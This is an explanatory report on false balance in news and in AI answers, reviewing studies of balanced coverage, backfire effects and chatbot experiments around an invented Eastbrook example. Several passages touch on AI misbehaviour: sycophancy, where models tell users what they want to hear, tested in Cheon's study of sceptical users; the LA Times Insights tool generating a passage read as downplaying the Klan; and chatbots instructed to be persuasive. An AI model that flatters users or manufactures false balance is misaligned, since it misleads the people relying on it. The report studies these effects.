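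| | Study 1: strong belief (84 people) | Study 1: weak belief (93) | Study 2: strong belief (23) | Study 2: weak belief (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.48 | 4.39 | 5.54 | 4.54 |
| Attitude to the chatbot | 5.98 | 4.55 | 6.25 | 5.19 |
| Intention to use it | 5.86 | 4.05 | 6.09 | 4.91 |

In both studies, believers liked Infobot more than people with weak conspiracy beliefs did, on every scale. Dubey and colleagues suggest that believers feel mainstream news ignores their views and appreciate a source that doesn't. The people with weak beliefs were lukewarm. In the first study, their intention to use Infobot averaged almost exactly 4, the midpoint of the scale.

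This is encouraging for anyone who wants conspiracy believers to see any mainstream news, but the evidence is weak. The second study had only 23 believers. More importantly, neither study included a chatbot with one-sided news, so the believers may like chatbots in general more than other people do. The instructions also told participants that news chatbots offer "a balanced selection of news items", which may have led them to see Infobot as fair.

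Infobot was also less demanding than a side-by-side answer, because it let users choose what to read. They could meet the minimum of four articles without opening any from the other side. In the first study, believers chose mainstream articles about as often as other participants did (55% of the time against 57%), but they spent less time on three of the four, averaging 13 seconds on one of them against 30 for other participants. An assistant that puts both cases in one answer makes the other side harder to skip, and believers might like that less.

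### Why can't approval stand in for accuracy?

The Infobot studies also show why popularity is a poor way to judge a news answer. Scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing climate change, so giving half the headlines to people who dispute the need for action, some of whom allege a plot, risks false balance. Infobot was most popular with the people whose least supported beliefs got half the space.

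The same thing could happen in Eastbrook. Suppose an assistant can give two answers about the online form, and residents would rate them like this (the scores are invented):

| Answer | Supporters of the cut | Opponents of the cut | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: presents the form theory and the objections to it, without the insurance figures | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| B: adds that insurance claims rose by 11%, so the form probably explains little | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

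Both answers are on the frontier because each scores higher with one side. A is the choice under maximum equal approval because its approval gap is smaller. But B answers the factual question better, and supporters dislike it because it includes the evidence against their position.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval "is not synonymous with truth", and they deliberately chose value disputes for their experiment. They still expect the standard to push assistants towards accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. In the example, opponents who noticed that A left out the insurance figures would lower its score.

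But an opponent who has never heard of the insurance figures can't object when an answer leaves them out. The experiment didn't test whether people approve more of accurate answers, whether anyone understood an issue better after reading a balanced answer, or how far false balance misleads readers.

Coverage has the same weakness. The *Roadmap* counts an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Under the second condition, a false belief enters the Overton window once enough people hold it. The *Roadmap* warns that a badly drawn window can lead to false balance.

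A developer could keep the advantages of maximum equal approval by applying it only after checking the facts. In Eastbrook, that would rule out A, which withholds evidence that bears directly on the question. The developer could then test versions of B to find the one that both sides approve of most equally. One version might acknowledge that supporters are right about the regional rise in burglary, then immediately give the insurance figures. Supporters would still learn that the form explains little, but they might find the answer easier to accept.

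## When does giving both sides mislead?

An answer that presents Eastbrook's online-form theory as evenly disputed and leaves out the insurance figures is a small case of false balance. Newspapers made the same mistake on much bigger subjects, and researchers have studied the results for over twenty years.

### What happened in climate reporting?

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined how four leading US newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They read a random sample of 636 of the 3,543 news articles they found, and 340 of those discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming. Throughout the 1990s, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists said with growing confidence that humans were contributing.

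| How the article treated the human contribution | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented only the case that humans contribute | 20 | 5.9% |
| Gave both sides but stressed the human contribution | 120 | 35.3% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 179 | 52.6% |
| Gave both sides but stressed the doubts | 21 | 6.2% |

Boykoff and Boykoff thought the articles that best matched the science were those that presented both sides but stressed the human contribution to global warming. Articles that gave both sides roughly equal attention were the most common overall. In 1988 and 1989, most coverage stressed the human contribution, but balanced articles became the most common from 1990, while the scientific case for human-caused warming was getting stronger.

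The researchers attribute the change to politics and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources for reporters. They also describe an industry plan, leaked in 1998, to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations. One of its measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If reporters always look for a second side, someone will supply one. An assistant that searches the web for opposing views has the same weakness, since it can find partisan websites that pose as local newspapers.

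Boykoff and Boykoff's 53% is a much better estimate of false balance than their 78%, which comes from articles about what to do. Of 367 such articles, 287 gave balanced attention to cautious and urgent measures, and they called this bias too, because scientists had urged immediate and mandatory action. A post on the blog Inkstain, *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that the study mixes up what the science says with what ought to be done. Whether to make emission cuts compulsory depends partly on who should pay and how much the future matters, and climate scientists have no special authority over either.

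### Does false balance change what readers believe?

The newspaper study counted articles, so it couldn't show how they affected readers. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested this with the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read an article that gave claims for and against the link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or something unrelated.

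People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, apparently because the article made them more likely to think that experts were divided. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), a companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, found that the balanced article also made participants less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

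The effect of a single falsely balanced article can be small. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, asked American adults what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The true figure is about 97%. People who had read no article guessed 68.9% on average, and people who had read a falsely balanced one guessed 63.5%. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. The article had no significant effect on whether people themselves accepted climate change or supported policies against it.

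Small effects may add up if people keep seeing the same claim. *‘Fuel to the fire’*, a summary of research at the Australian National University, reports that climate sceptics' claims seemed truer to people who had seen them before, even those who were very worried about climate change. An assistant that repeats a weak theory in every answer for the sake of balance may make it more believable.

### Can readers correct for it?

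In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether false balance misleads even readers who know how many experts are on each side. The study gave all participants the exact numbers.

In his first experiment, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score out of 100. Half the films had won wide praise and half had divided the critics. Some participants also read an extract from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative, labelled as such.

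The extracts added almost no information to the numbers, but people who read them distinguished less sharply between the two groups of films. The effect was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in three versions of the experiment. It was largest when participants had to rate each extract, which ensured that they read it. The extracts lowered the estimates for the good films by only about 2 to 5 points.

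The next experiment is closer to political news. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the percentage of a panel of leading economists who agreed with it:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
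| Automation is a central reason why typical US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants also read two comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. On the carbon tax and taxi fares, the comments made people see much less agreement than the percentages showed, and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On automation and the minimum wage, the comments made little difference. This difference between the issues accounted for about 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in people's ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.028). That is a modest effect, but it appeared even though every participant had the correct percentages on the same screen.

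Koehler offers several possible reasons. Readers may give the dissenter too much weight even when they know he was chosen for dissenting. Two opposing voices may also pull readers' estimates towards the middle, or the conflict may make them feel unsure. The experiments couldn't separate these explanations. They also used topics that few people feel strongly about, so committed partisans might react differently.

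An assistant can also mislead people by quoting only one expert. One of the economists wrote that the evidence on the minimum wage "now pretty decisively shows no employment effect", although the panel was almost evenly split. Giving both sides would be more accurate in this case.

### Do weight-of-evidence statements repair the damage?

In three experiments reported in *When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021), reading a contrarian's view of climate change made people think that experts agreed less, even when the article also presented the mainstream view. It made no difference whether the contrarian had relevant expertise. When participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement (a summary of which view the evidence supports), the effect disappeared, and some beliefs became more accurate than before.

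Cook and his colleagues had people read about the 97% consensus before the falsely balanced article. Their average guess at the level of consensus was 86.1%, compared with 68.9% among people who had read neither.

These results look more hopeful than Koehler's, but they don't contradict him. Koehler compared people who had the numbers and the two comments with people who had only the numbers. Cook's comparison group had no information about the consensus. It is quite possible that a weight-of-evidence statement leaves readers better informed than they were, but that a contrarian view beside it reduces the benefit. Cook and his colleagues had no group that read the statement without the article, so they couldn't measure that reduction.

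The form of the statement matters too. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020), 887 participants, mostly German students, watched a mock television debate about vaccinating against an invented disease. Three supporters of the vaccine faced three opponents in some versions, and five supporters faced one opponent in others.

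Having supporters outnumber opponents in the debate didn't reliably help, even when all the guests spoke. More than 80% of those asked remembered how many opponents there were, so people noticed the imbalance but didn't treat it as evidence. Explaining false balance to viewers before the debate reduced the harm, but the effects were small and, in one experiment, there was no effect on general attitudes to the vaccine. Having a supporter answer the opponent's claims directly usually helped more.

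This adds to the doubts about OpenAI's rule of giving positions unequal space. The experiment varied the number of speakers rather than sentences, so it isn't a direct test of the rule, but viewers learned little even when five speakers debated one.

A weight-of-evidence statement can also succeed without changing anyone's politics. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, a sceptical look at this research, cites one study in which telling people about the scientific consensus had no effect on their support for climate policies, and another in which it didn't change their beliefs about climate change. Those results aren't a failure for an assistant that is supposed to leave political choices to its users.

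### What if a reporter says who is right?

Political reporters often face two competing claims that anyone could check. Printing both without checking them is known as "he said, she said" journalism. Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports* (2011) describes an experiment in which Raymond Pingree gave 538 students a made-up story about a health care bill. In the story, the bill's opponents claimed that it would cost far more than estimated and that it duplicated Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Half the students read a version that left these disputes open, and the others read one that included facts showing who was right.

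Among students who cared about health care, those who read the open version were less confident that they could find the truth in politics. Pingree suspects that people who feel this way may stop following politics or become more tolerant of dishonest politicians, but the experiment didn't test that.

Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014), in *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking*, then tested what readers think of a reporter who settles disputes. They wrote a story about a protest against a company that got out of hand, with two versions of the facts. Half of the 436 students in the experiment got three extra paragraphs that weighed the competing claims against the evidence. The American Press Institute gives their average ratings on scales from 0 to 10:

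| Rating | Dispute left open | Dispute settled |
|---|---|---|
| The article is unbiased and credible | 5.23 | 5.64 |
| It satisfied a need for information | 3.80 | 4.45 |
| I would read another story on related issues | 5.56 | 5.97 |

The extra paragraphs also made readers' beliefs more accurate, whatever their politics. The ratings rose only slightly, but many editors would have expected them to fall, because a reporter who takes sides on the facts risks looking partisan.

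There are two reasons for caution. First, the evidence in the story showed that the company was right on some points and the protesters on others, which is easier to accept than a verdict entirely against one's own side. Second, the extra paragraphs made students who weren't interested in the issues less confident that they could find the truth in politics. In Pingree's first experiment, leaving a dispute open reduced this confidence among interested readers. People who ask an assistant about a dispute are probably more like the interested students, since they chose the question.

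### What went wrong at the Los Angeles Times?

In March 2025, the Los Angeles Times began adding AI-written opposing views to its opinion pieces. The tool, called Insights, estimated where a piece fell on the political spectrum, summarised its argument and listed different views from other sources. The newspaper's editorial staff did not write the analysis. According to the newspaper's explainer, *L.A. Times Insights*, the tool was "intended only to give readers additional perspectives" and did not judge a piece's quality or viewpoint. B&T's *LA Times AI Tool Pulled* quotes the Los Angeles Times' owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, calling the feature "the next evolution of the LA Times".

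The aim was reasonable. An opinion column is one-sided by design, and most readers of a column about taxes or policing would learn something from a fair account of the other side.

One of the first columns to get this treatment was about the Ku Klux Klan. According to The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day*, columnist Gustavo Arellano was writing about Anaheim, which had failed to mark the hundredth anniversary of the removal of four council members with Klan links. He called the Klan's presence a "stain" on the city's history.

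Under the heading "Different Views on the Topic", Insights added that local histories occasionally describe the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement". Ryan Mac, a New York Times reporter, drew attention to the passage and complained that it read like a "well, actually" about the Klan (UTS 2025, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney). The newspaper removed the feature from the column a day after the launch, as TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reported, but kept it on other opinion pieces.

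The passage is more ambiguous than some headlines suggested. It ended with the words "minimizing its ideological threat", which could be a criticism of those local histories. Read that way, it supports Arellano's point that Anaheim has been too forgiving of its past. But it appeared under a heading for views different from his, so a reader would naturally take it as a defence of the Klan.

A better prompt might have prevented that sentence, but the tool's design made something like it likely. If every column must have an opposing view, the tool has to produce one even where no respectable opponent exists. People who agree entirely about the Klan could still disagree about a related question, how a city should commemorate a shameful episode. An assistant that adds opposing views should first work out which claim, if any, reasonable people dispute.

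### Do AI models retreat into false balance?

AI models often tell users what they seem to want to hear, so they might give a climate sceptic a falsely balanced answer. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this in three small models that anyone can download: Mistral, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The models wrote 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution to users who sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

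None of the models responded to scepticism with false balance. Cheon measured how often they used phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented the question as two-sided. On climate change, Llama's rate of consensus phrases nearly tripled when the user was strongly sceptical, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rate rose by less, and its tone softened. Mistral's rate hardly changed, but Cheon found signs that Mistral barely detected the user's scepticism, so the rate may have stayed steady by luck.

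Llama, however, corrected myths about vaccines slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. After five rounds of growing scepticism about climate change, it stated basic facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly, and its average assertiveness score barely moved (from 2.63 to 2.54). Qwen became less assertive overall.

Llama's reaction isn't ideal either. A user's doubts don't change the evidence, so they shouldn't make a model's answer more certain. A sceptic who gets a more insistent answer than everyone else may reasonably feel lectured.

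Cheon's study of three models can show that models don't inevitably fall into false balance, but not how today's assistants behave. The three models have only seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and were already old when Cheon published the study in July 2026. The much larger models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could be better or worse at avoiding false balance.

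The topics were also unusually easy, because each has an overwhelming, well-known consensus that appears throughout a model's training text. Eastbrook's online form has no such consensus, so a model would have to work out that the insurance figures count against the theory. A model's habits on one subject may also not carry over to another, as Llama's weaker answers on vaccine myths suggest.

### What if the experts are wrong?

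A weight-of-evidence statement requires someone to weigh the evidence, and some critics don't trust anyone to do that. *The Refs Are Working Us*, an essay in The New Atlantis, describes how fact-checking, still new in 2012, grew into an industry of more than 400 websites, with platforms such as Meta using it to moderate posts. A partisan or careless fact-checker with that influence can do a lot of damage. An assistant with a slanted view of the evidence could do more, since it would repeat the same error to millions of people in private conversations.

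The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, responded to Boykoff and Boykoff's study with *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, which accuses them of "essentially making a case for censorship". The institute had a stake, because the study had named it among the lobby groups that influenced US climate policy. The censorship charge doesn't apply to weight-of-evidence statements, which keep the minority's view in the article and add how much support it has.

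The worry about bad judgement is more serious. Boykoff and Boykoff themselves gave scientists' calls for compulsory action the same kind of authority as their agreement about the cause of warming, and an assistant could easily make the same mistake. Experts also change their minds. In early 2020, US health officials advised healthy people not to wear masks against the coronavirus, but reversed that advice in April. In March, an assistant could correctly have written that US health officials advised against masks for healthy people, but if it had written that masks don't protect healthy people, it would have stated as fact something that officials were about to abandon.

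Attributing a claim to its source protects an assistant from some of the source's errors, especially if the assistant also gives the claim's date and the evidence for it. The reader can then check the reasoning instead of having to trust the assistant. But the assistant still has to choose which experts to cite, and a biased assistant could pick the ones it agrees with.

An assistant that stays out of a factual dispute can still mislead readers, because they draw conclusions from its silence. Dixon and Clarke's participants read two sets of claims and inferred that doctors were divided. This inference is especially misleading when a politician is on one side. In September 2025, President Trump warned that taking paracetamol in pregnancy could cause autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 medical review, argues that coverage misled the public when it treated his warnings and scientists'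 rebuttals as equally valid. An assistant can be neutral between the president and his opponents and still report that independent experts see no good evidence that paracetamol causes autism.

The critics are right that an assistant's confidence should depend on how good the evidence is. The assistant should state a study's finding plainly if several independent teams have confirmed it, say "probably" if the evidence is a single suggestive figure, and admit that nobody knows if researchers have found nothing.

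### What should the Eastbrook resident read?

Most of these experiments told people how many experts were on each side. Nobody has polled criminologists about Eastbrook, so an assistant has to rely on the evidence itself. It might answer the factual part of the resident's question like this:

> Some supporters of the cut say that the city's new online form inflated the burglary count. The form probably explains little of the rise, because insurance claims, which don't go through it, rose by 11%. Opponents say that the cut caused the rise. The figures don't show that, because burglaries also rose by 9% in neighbouring cities that made no cut, and one year is too short to separate a small effect from chance.

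The answer includes both camps' claims but puts the evidence beside each one. The experiments don't show where a weight-of-evidence statement works best. It helped before the article in Cook's experiment and after it in Imundo and Rapp's, and Koehler's table worked no better in one position than the other. But someone who copies a claim into a message is more likely to copy the evidence too if the two are next to each other.

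This answer also disappoints both sides a little, as the one in the protest story did, because supporters lose the online form and opponents lose their proof. That should make it easier to accept than a verdict against one side, but not every dispute works out this way. If only the insurance claims had been in doubt, a fair answer would have gone against the supporters alone, and the assistant shouldn't have invented a fault on the other side for balance.

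Giving both sides of the causal question is less risky. Koehler's pairs of comments did little harm where the economists were divided, and Eastbrook's figures leave plenty of room for disagreement. The assistant still needs to say the question is open, because two confidently worded paragraphs could make the resident think each camp has proof.

An assistant should present both sides of whether the crisis teams are worth the money, without giving a verdict. The evidence about burglaries bears on that choice, but an assistant that went from "the form explains little" to "the cut was a mistake" would repeat Boykoff and Boykoff's error. People on both sides could accept everything in the answer above and still vote differently at the next council election.

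## Does reading the other side's case change minds or harden them?

Suppose an Eastbrook resident who supports the police cut gets an answer that includes the opponents' case and the insurance figures. This could go wrong in three ways. The resident might believe the online-form theory more strongly after reading evidence against it. They might read both camps' arguments and end up more firmly in favour of the cut. Or they might keep the same beliefs but dislike the cut's opponents more. People often call all three "backfire", but the evidence for each is different.

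### Do corrections strengthen false beliefs?

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the term famous. In autumn 2005, the two political scientists gave 130 students at an American university a mock news article in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. Some versions added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active weapons programme. The students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons and hid or destroyed them just before US troops arrived.

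Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the article without the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people mentally argue against unwelcome information and can think of so many points for their own side that they become more convinced of it.

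But there were only 33 conservatives, split between two versions, so each person counted for about six percentage points of their group's result. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version with new students the next spring, the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. The researchers weren't sure why. Conservatives may have cared less about the war by then, and the question was also simpler.

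Nyhan (2021) notes in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that the correction backfired in two of five experiments. Many journalists reported the result as a general law. ABC News, for example, said that unwelcome facts are "either ignored or twisted to support our positions".

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then looked for backfire on a much larger scale. According to Poynter (2016), an early version of their study had 8,100 participants, and corrections backfired on only one of its 36 topics, Iraqi weapons. The final version covered 52 topics and more than 10,100 people. Wood and Porter chose polarised issues where they thought backfire was most likely, but found none. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved people's beliefs on 85% of issues for liberals,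 96% for moderates and 83% for conservatives. Two further experiments, in *Processing political misinformation*, also found no backfire.

Nyhan now calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice". He had more reason than most people to defend the original finding, which makes his new view somewhat more credible. He also warns against expecting too much from corrections. They typically improve accuracy modestly and work less well on real political issues than on other subjects.

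The Eastbrook resident will therefore probably believe the online-form theory a little less after reading the insurance figures, but may still support the cut just as strongly. Nyhan notes that people often accept a fact and then interpret it to suit their politics, for instance by blaming someone else. The resident might accept that burglaries really rose and blame the regional trend, which is a reasonable position while the cause remains unclear.

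### Do opposing arguments push people apart?

A side-by-side answer mostly contains arguments rather than corrections. The best-known evidence that arguments from both sides polarise people is a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper.

Researchers chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that favoured their side as 3.1 points better conducted than the other, and opponents rated theirs as 1.8 points better. After reading the same two studies, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points more hostile to it.

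The experiment had two weaknesses. Every student read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. The psychologists also asked students how much their views had changed instead of measuring the views before and after. Guess and Coppock (2018) fixed both problems in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* by measuring people's views in advance, then randomly assigning people to read different mixtures of evidence.

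Guess and Coppock ran three experiments: one on gun control with 2,122 people, one on the minimum wage with 1,169 and one on the death penalty with 686. The last two figures come from *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a list of small corrections that don't change the conclusions. Of their 24 main estimates, 23 showed people moving in the direction of the evidence, although many of these movements were too small to distinguish from chance.

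The gun control experiment took place about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, when emotions were high. The evidence changed few people's views, but when it did, they shifted in the direction it supported. Evidence that gun laws don't work lowered support for stricter laws by about seven percentage points among people who had favoured them.

In the death penalty experiment, some people read two reports that the penalty deters crime and others read two reports that it doesn't. Afterward, the two groups' beliefs about deterrence differed by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the penalty. Their support for the penalty itself changed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

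Some participants saw one argument or report from each side, which is the closest any of these experiments came to a side-by-side answer. Guess and Coppock's estimates allow a comparison with people who saw videos with no argument or reports with inconclusive findings:

| Effect of seeing both sides | Initial opponents | Initial supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage | +$0.60 | +$0.49 |
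| Support for raising the minimum wage (1–7) | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Belief that the death penalty deters crime (1–7) | +0.30 | +0.28 |
| Support for the death penalty (1–7) | +0.06 | +0.19 |

Opponents and supporters moved in the same direction in every row. If both sides' arguments had driven them apart, the two columns would have opposite signs. Only three of the eight figures are statistically significant: both figures for the preferred wage and the 0.30 for opponents' belief in deterrence.

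Less reassuringly, one of the four pairings of minimum-wage videos left opinions more spread out than the videos with no argument did. Some people may have hardened their views, or some may have moved further than others in the same direction. Guess and Coppock also point out that an average can hide a few people who react badly.

Guess and Coppock (2020) report in an appendix that they repeated the Stanford procedure with 118 people, who also said they had moved apart, and by even more than the Stanford students had. However, no replication that compared views before and after has found people moving apart. People who read both sides seem to feel more convinced without becoming more extreme, which may explain what the Stanford students reported. A company that asked users whether an answer had changed their minds could therefore be badly misled.

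The Stanford students' ratings of the two studies are easier to trust. A supporter of Eastbrook's cut will probably find the opponents' paragraph weaker. But people can rate an argument as poor and still move slightly towards it, so a low rating doesn't show that the paragraph failed.

### Does it matter whether the answer replies to an argument?

An assistant can mention an argument or mention it and reply to it:

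> Supporters of the cut say that the new online form inflated the burglary count.

> Supporters of the cut say the new online form inflated the burglary count, but insurance claims, which don't go through the form, rose 11%.

Persuasion researchers call a message that includes the opposing case "two-sided". In 1999, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe reviewed about a hundred experiments that compared two-sided messages with one-sided ones. Two-sided messages that answered the opposing argument were more persuasive than one-sided messages, and audiences found them more credible. Two-sided messages that left the argument unanswered were less persuasive than one-sided ones. Both differences in persuasiveness were small, with correlations below 0.1.

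Hearing both sides can also prepare people for opposing arguments they hear later. In 1953, the psychologists Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis described an experiment in which students heard a one-sided or two-sided radio programme about how soon the Soviet Union could build many atomic bombs. A week later, some of them heard a programme arguing the opposite. Among those students, the effect of the one-sided programme almost disappeared, but most of the effect of the two-sided one remained. An Eastbrook resident who has read only a neutral summary may be unprepared when a neighbour brings up the online form.

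These experiments tested messages written to persuade, so they bear only indirectly on side-by-side answers. On the online form, the assistant has a conclusion to convey and should answer the supporters' claim. On whether the crisis teams are worth the money, the assistant isn't trying to persuade anyone. If presenting both cases without rebutting either makes each slightly less persuasive, that is arguably what a neutral answer should do.

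### Does contact with the other side increase dislike?

The most worrying result comes from a Twitter experiment that Christopher Bail and colleagues published in 2018. It included 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site regularly. The researchers offered some of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side.

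Republicans who got the offer to follow the liberal account became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale. Bail and colleagues estimated a shift of 0.60 points for those who followed it attentively. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could have been due to chance.

This experiment measured people's positions on political issues. It is often cited as proof that contact with the other side breeds hostility, but it didn't measure how people felt about the other party. It is better evidence that opposing arguments can push people's positions further apart, which conflicts with Guess and Coppock's results. The results may differ because Guess and Coppock showed people a reasoned case, while the Twitter accounts sent a month of short posts, many from politicians and activists whom the participants already distrusted.

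The economist Ro'ee Levy measured dislike directly in a Facebook experiment with about 37,000 Americans, published in 2021. He randomly offered people subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. About two months later, people offered outlets from the other side felt less hostile to the opposing party than people offered outlets from their own side, by about 0.03 standard deviations. That difference is tiny, though many people didn't take up the offer. The offers did not measurably change people's political opinions.

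*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the two experiments and notes that Levy used news outlets rather than opinion leaders. That difference could plausibly explain the different results, which would be good news for assistants, because a calm account of the other side's case is more like a news article than a stream of partisan posts. However, the experiments also differed in platform, outcome measured and how people came to see the content, so nobody can be sure which difference mattered.

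David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN. According to CJR (2022), they recruited registered voters who regularly watched Fox and hardly ever watched CNN. The participants said they watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% were Republicans. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that 304 of the 763 participants got $15 an hour to watch CNN instead during September 2020, and that they averaged 5.8 hours a week. The researchers quizzed them regularly to make sure they had watched.

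These viewers moved towards what CNN was reporting, whereas the Republicans on Twitter became more conservative. The viewers were about 5 percentage points more likely than the other participants to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They were also about 10 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot, a belief that feeds dislike of those supporters.

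*Priority Theme Spotlight*, Picot's interview with the two researchers, attributes the result to "partisan coverage filtering", in which each network reports information that helps its side and leaves out information that doesn't. The viewers learned things that Fox had not reported. A side-by-side answer could do the same for someone who gets all their news from one camp, if it includes the facts each camp leaves out as well as the arguments each makes.

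But CNN filters the news too. The experiment shows that a source committed viewers normally avoid can shift their views, and a slanted source could presumably shift them in the wrong direction just as easily. The experiment didn't test what happens when people get both networks' accounts together.

### What have experiments with chatbots found?

The four chatbot experiments below tested conversations or general research. None compared a side-by-side answer to a news question with another kind of answer, so they provide only indirect evidence about side-by-side answers.

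AISI's UK experiment was the most like ordinary use, because participants looked up political issues for themselves. Chatbots and search engines improved their beliefs about equally, even when AISI had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. Looking up a contested subject with a chatbot therefore doesn't seem to harden false beliefs on average. However, AISI didn't compare chatbots that gave one account with chatbots that gave several.

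#### Chatbots that defy partisan expectations

A side-by-side answer usually shows each camp saying what readers expect. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot breaks that pattern. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and describe their position on it. Each person then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot. The chatbot spoke as a member of the person's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

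The researchers measured how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap averaged 47.5 points beforehand. This table shows how each group's gap changed compared with that of people who talked to an agreeable member of their own party:

| Chatbot | Change in the gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points | People felt warmer towards the other party |
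| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points | People felt cooler towards their own party |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points | People felt warmer towards the other party |

The disagreeing chatbot from the other party is the closest to the opposing half of a side-by-side answer. It didn't increase dislike, but the apparent improvement disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who had correctly recognised the chatbot's position. They suspect its polite tone explains part of the result. None of the conversations measurably changed people's positions in either direction.

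The results suggest that an assistant giving a side-by-side answer could also mention any Eastbrook police officers who publicly support the crisis teams, so that readers don't assume everyone in a group thinks alike. It would have to say how common such officers are, or it would create a new false impression.

People enjoyed these conversations less. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.28 points lower with the agreeable member of the other party than with the agreeable member of their own, and 0.71 points lower with the disagreeable one.

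#### Arguing with a chatbot

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people become more open-minded by hearing the other side's arguments or by having to make them. Of the 527 American participants, 469 argued with a chatbot about an issue such as postal voting. Some defended their own view while the chatbot argued against it, and others argued against their own view. The remaining 58 wrote an essay alone, either for or against their own view.

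People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than devil's advocates did, and the gap between their opinions of people who agreed with them and people who disagreed shrank more. Both differences were about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had expected devil's advocates to change more, as students do in classroom debates. One likely reason for the result is that devil's advocates spent the session reading a fluent defence of what they already believed.

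People who defended their own view against the chatbot shifted their position by 0.43 standard deviations more than people who defended theirs in an essay. That estimate is uncertain because so few people wrote essays. When people were defending their own view, a combative chatbot worked about as well as a collaborative one, although Zhu and colleagues had predicted that the combative one would make them dig in.

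This suggests that an assistant presenting news should write out the opposing case instead of asking the user to imagine it. But the typical conversation lasted 16 minutes, and the chatbot argued for only one side. In a value dispute, an assistant shouldn't try to persuade anyone. Giving both cases in one answer may help, because their persuasive effects could partly cancel out.

In the same study, people who defended their view against the chatbot ended up with slightly lower support for democratic norms than the essay writers. This may be partly an artefact, because 44% of participants began with the highest possible score and could only stay there or fall.

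#### Warnings of political bias

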